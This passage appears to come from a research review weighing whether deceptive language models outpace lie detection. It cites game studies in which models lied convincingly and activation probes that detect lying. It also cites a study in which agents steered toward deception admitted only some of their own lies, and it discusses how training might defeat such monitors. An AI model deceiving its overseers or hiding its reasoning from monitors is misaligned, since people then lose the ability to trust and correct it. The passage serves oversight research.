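The case that concealers have the advantage rests largely on contests where detectors see only what a deceiver says and does. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) suggests that language models deceive better than humans in Mafia, another game with hidden enemies. *WOLF* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which language models lied convincingly but were poor at spotting lies, and *Lies We Can See* reports that stronger models have been more persuasive deceivers. *Lies We Can See* also cautions that such studies used fixed prompts and models, so their results may partly reflect how the researchers set up the agents. The players had usually not been trained to detect lies, so weak detection may be the starting point of an arms race rather than its result.

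The case for detection is that a developer can read activations, ask questions, keep old opponents and set the penalties. Larger systems may also be easier to read, since probes generally improved with model size and Nyoma's signal did not weaken between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. If this continued, the systems best able to deceive would also be the easiest to read internally.

Concealment probably gains if developers judge systems by their output alone. Detection probably gains if they use detectors that read activations and keep some of those detectors out of training, but this depends on whether the internal signal of lying survives training. Nyoma leaves that question open. Telling a system to hide its lies did not remove the signal, but training might. Ying and colleagues found one reason for concern. Agents that revised their instructions without guidance, or with guidance towards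 honesty, acknowledged all of their own deceptions. When the researchers guided the revision towards deception, Gemini and Qwen acknowledged only 67% and 70% of theirs. They may have been lying about their lies, which a probe could in principle detect. If they had instead come to treat false claims as true, a probe that looks for known falsehoods would miss them.
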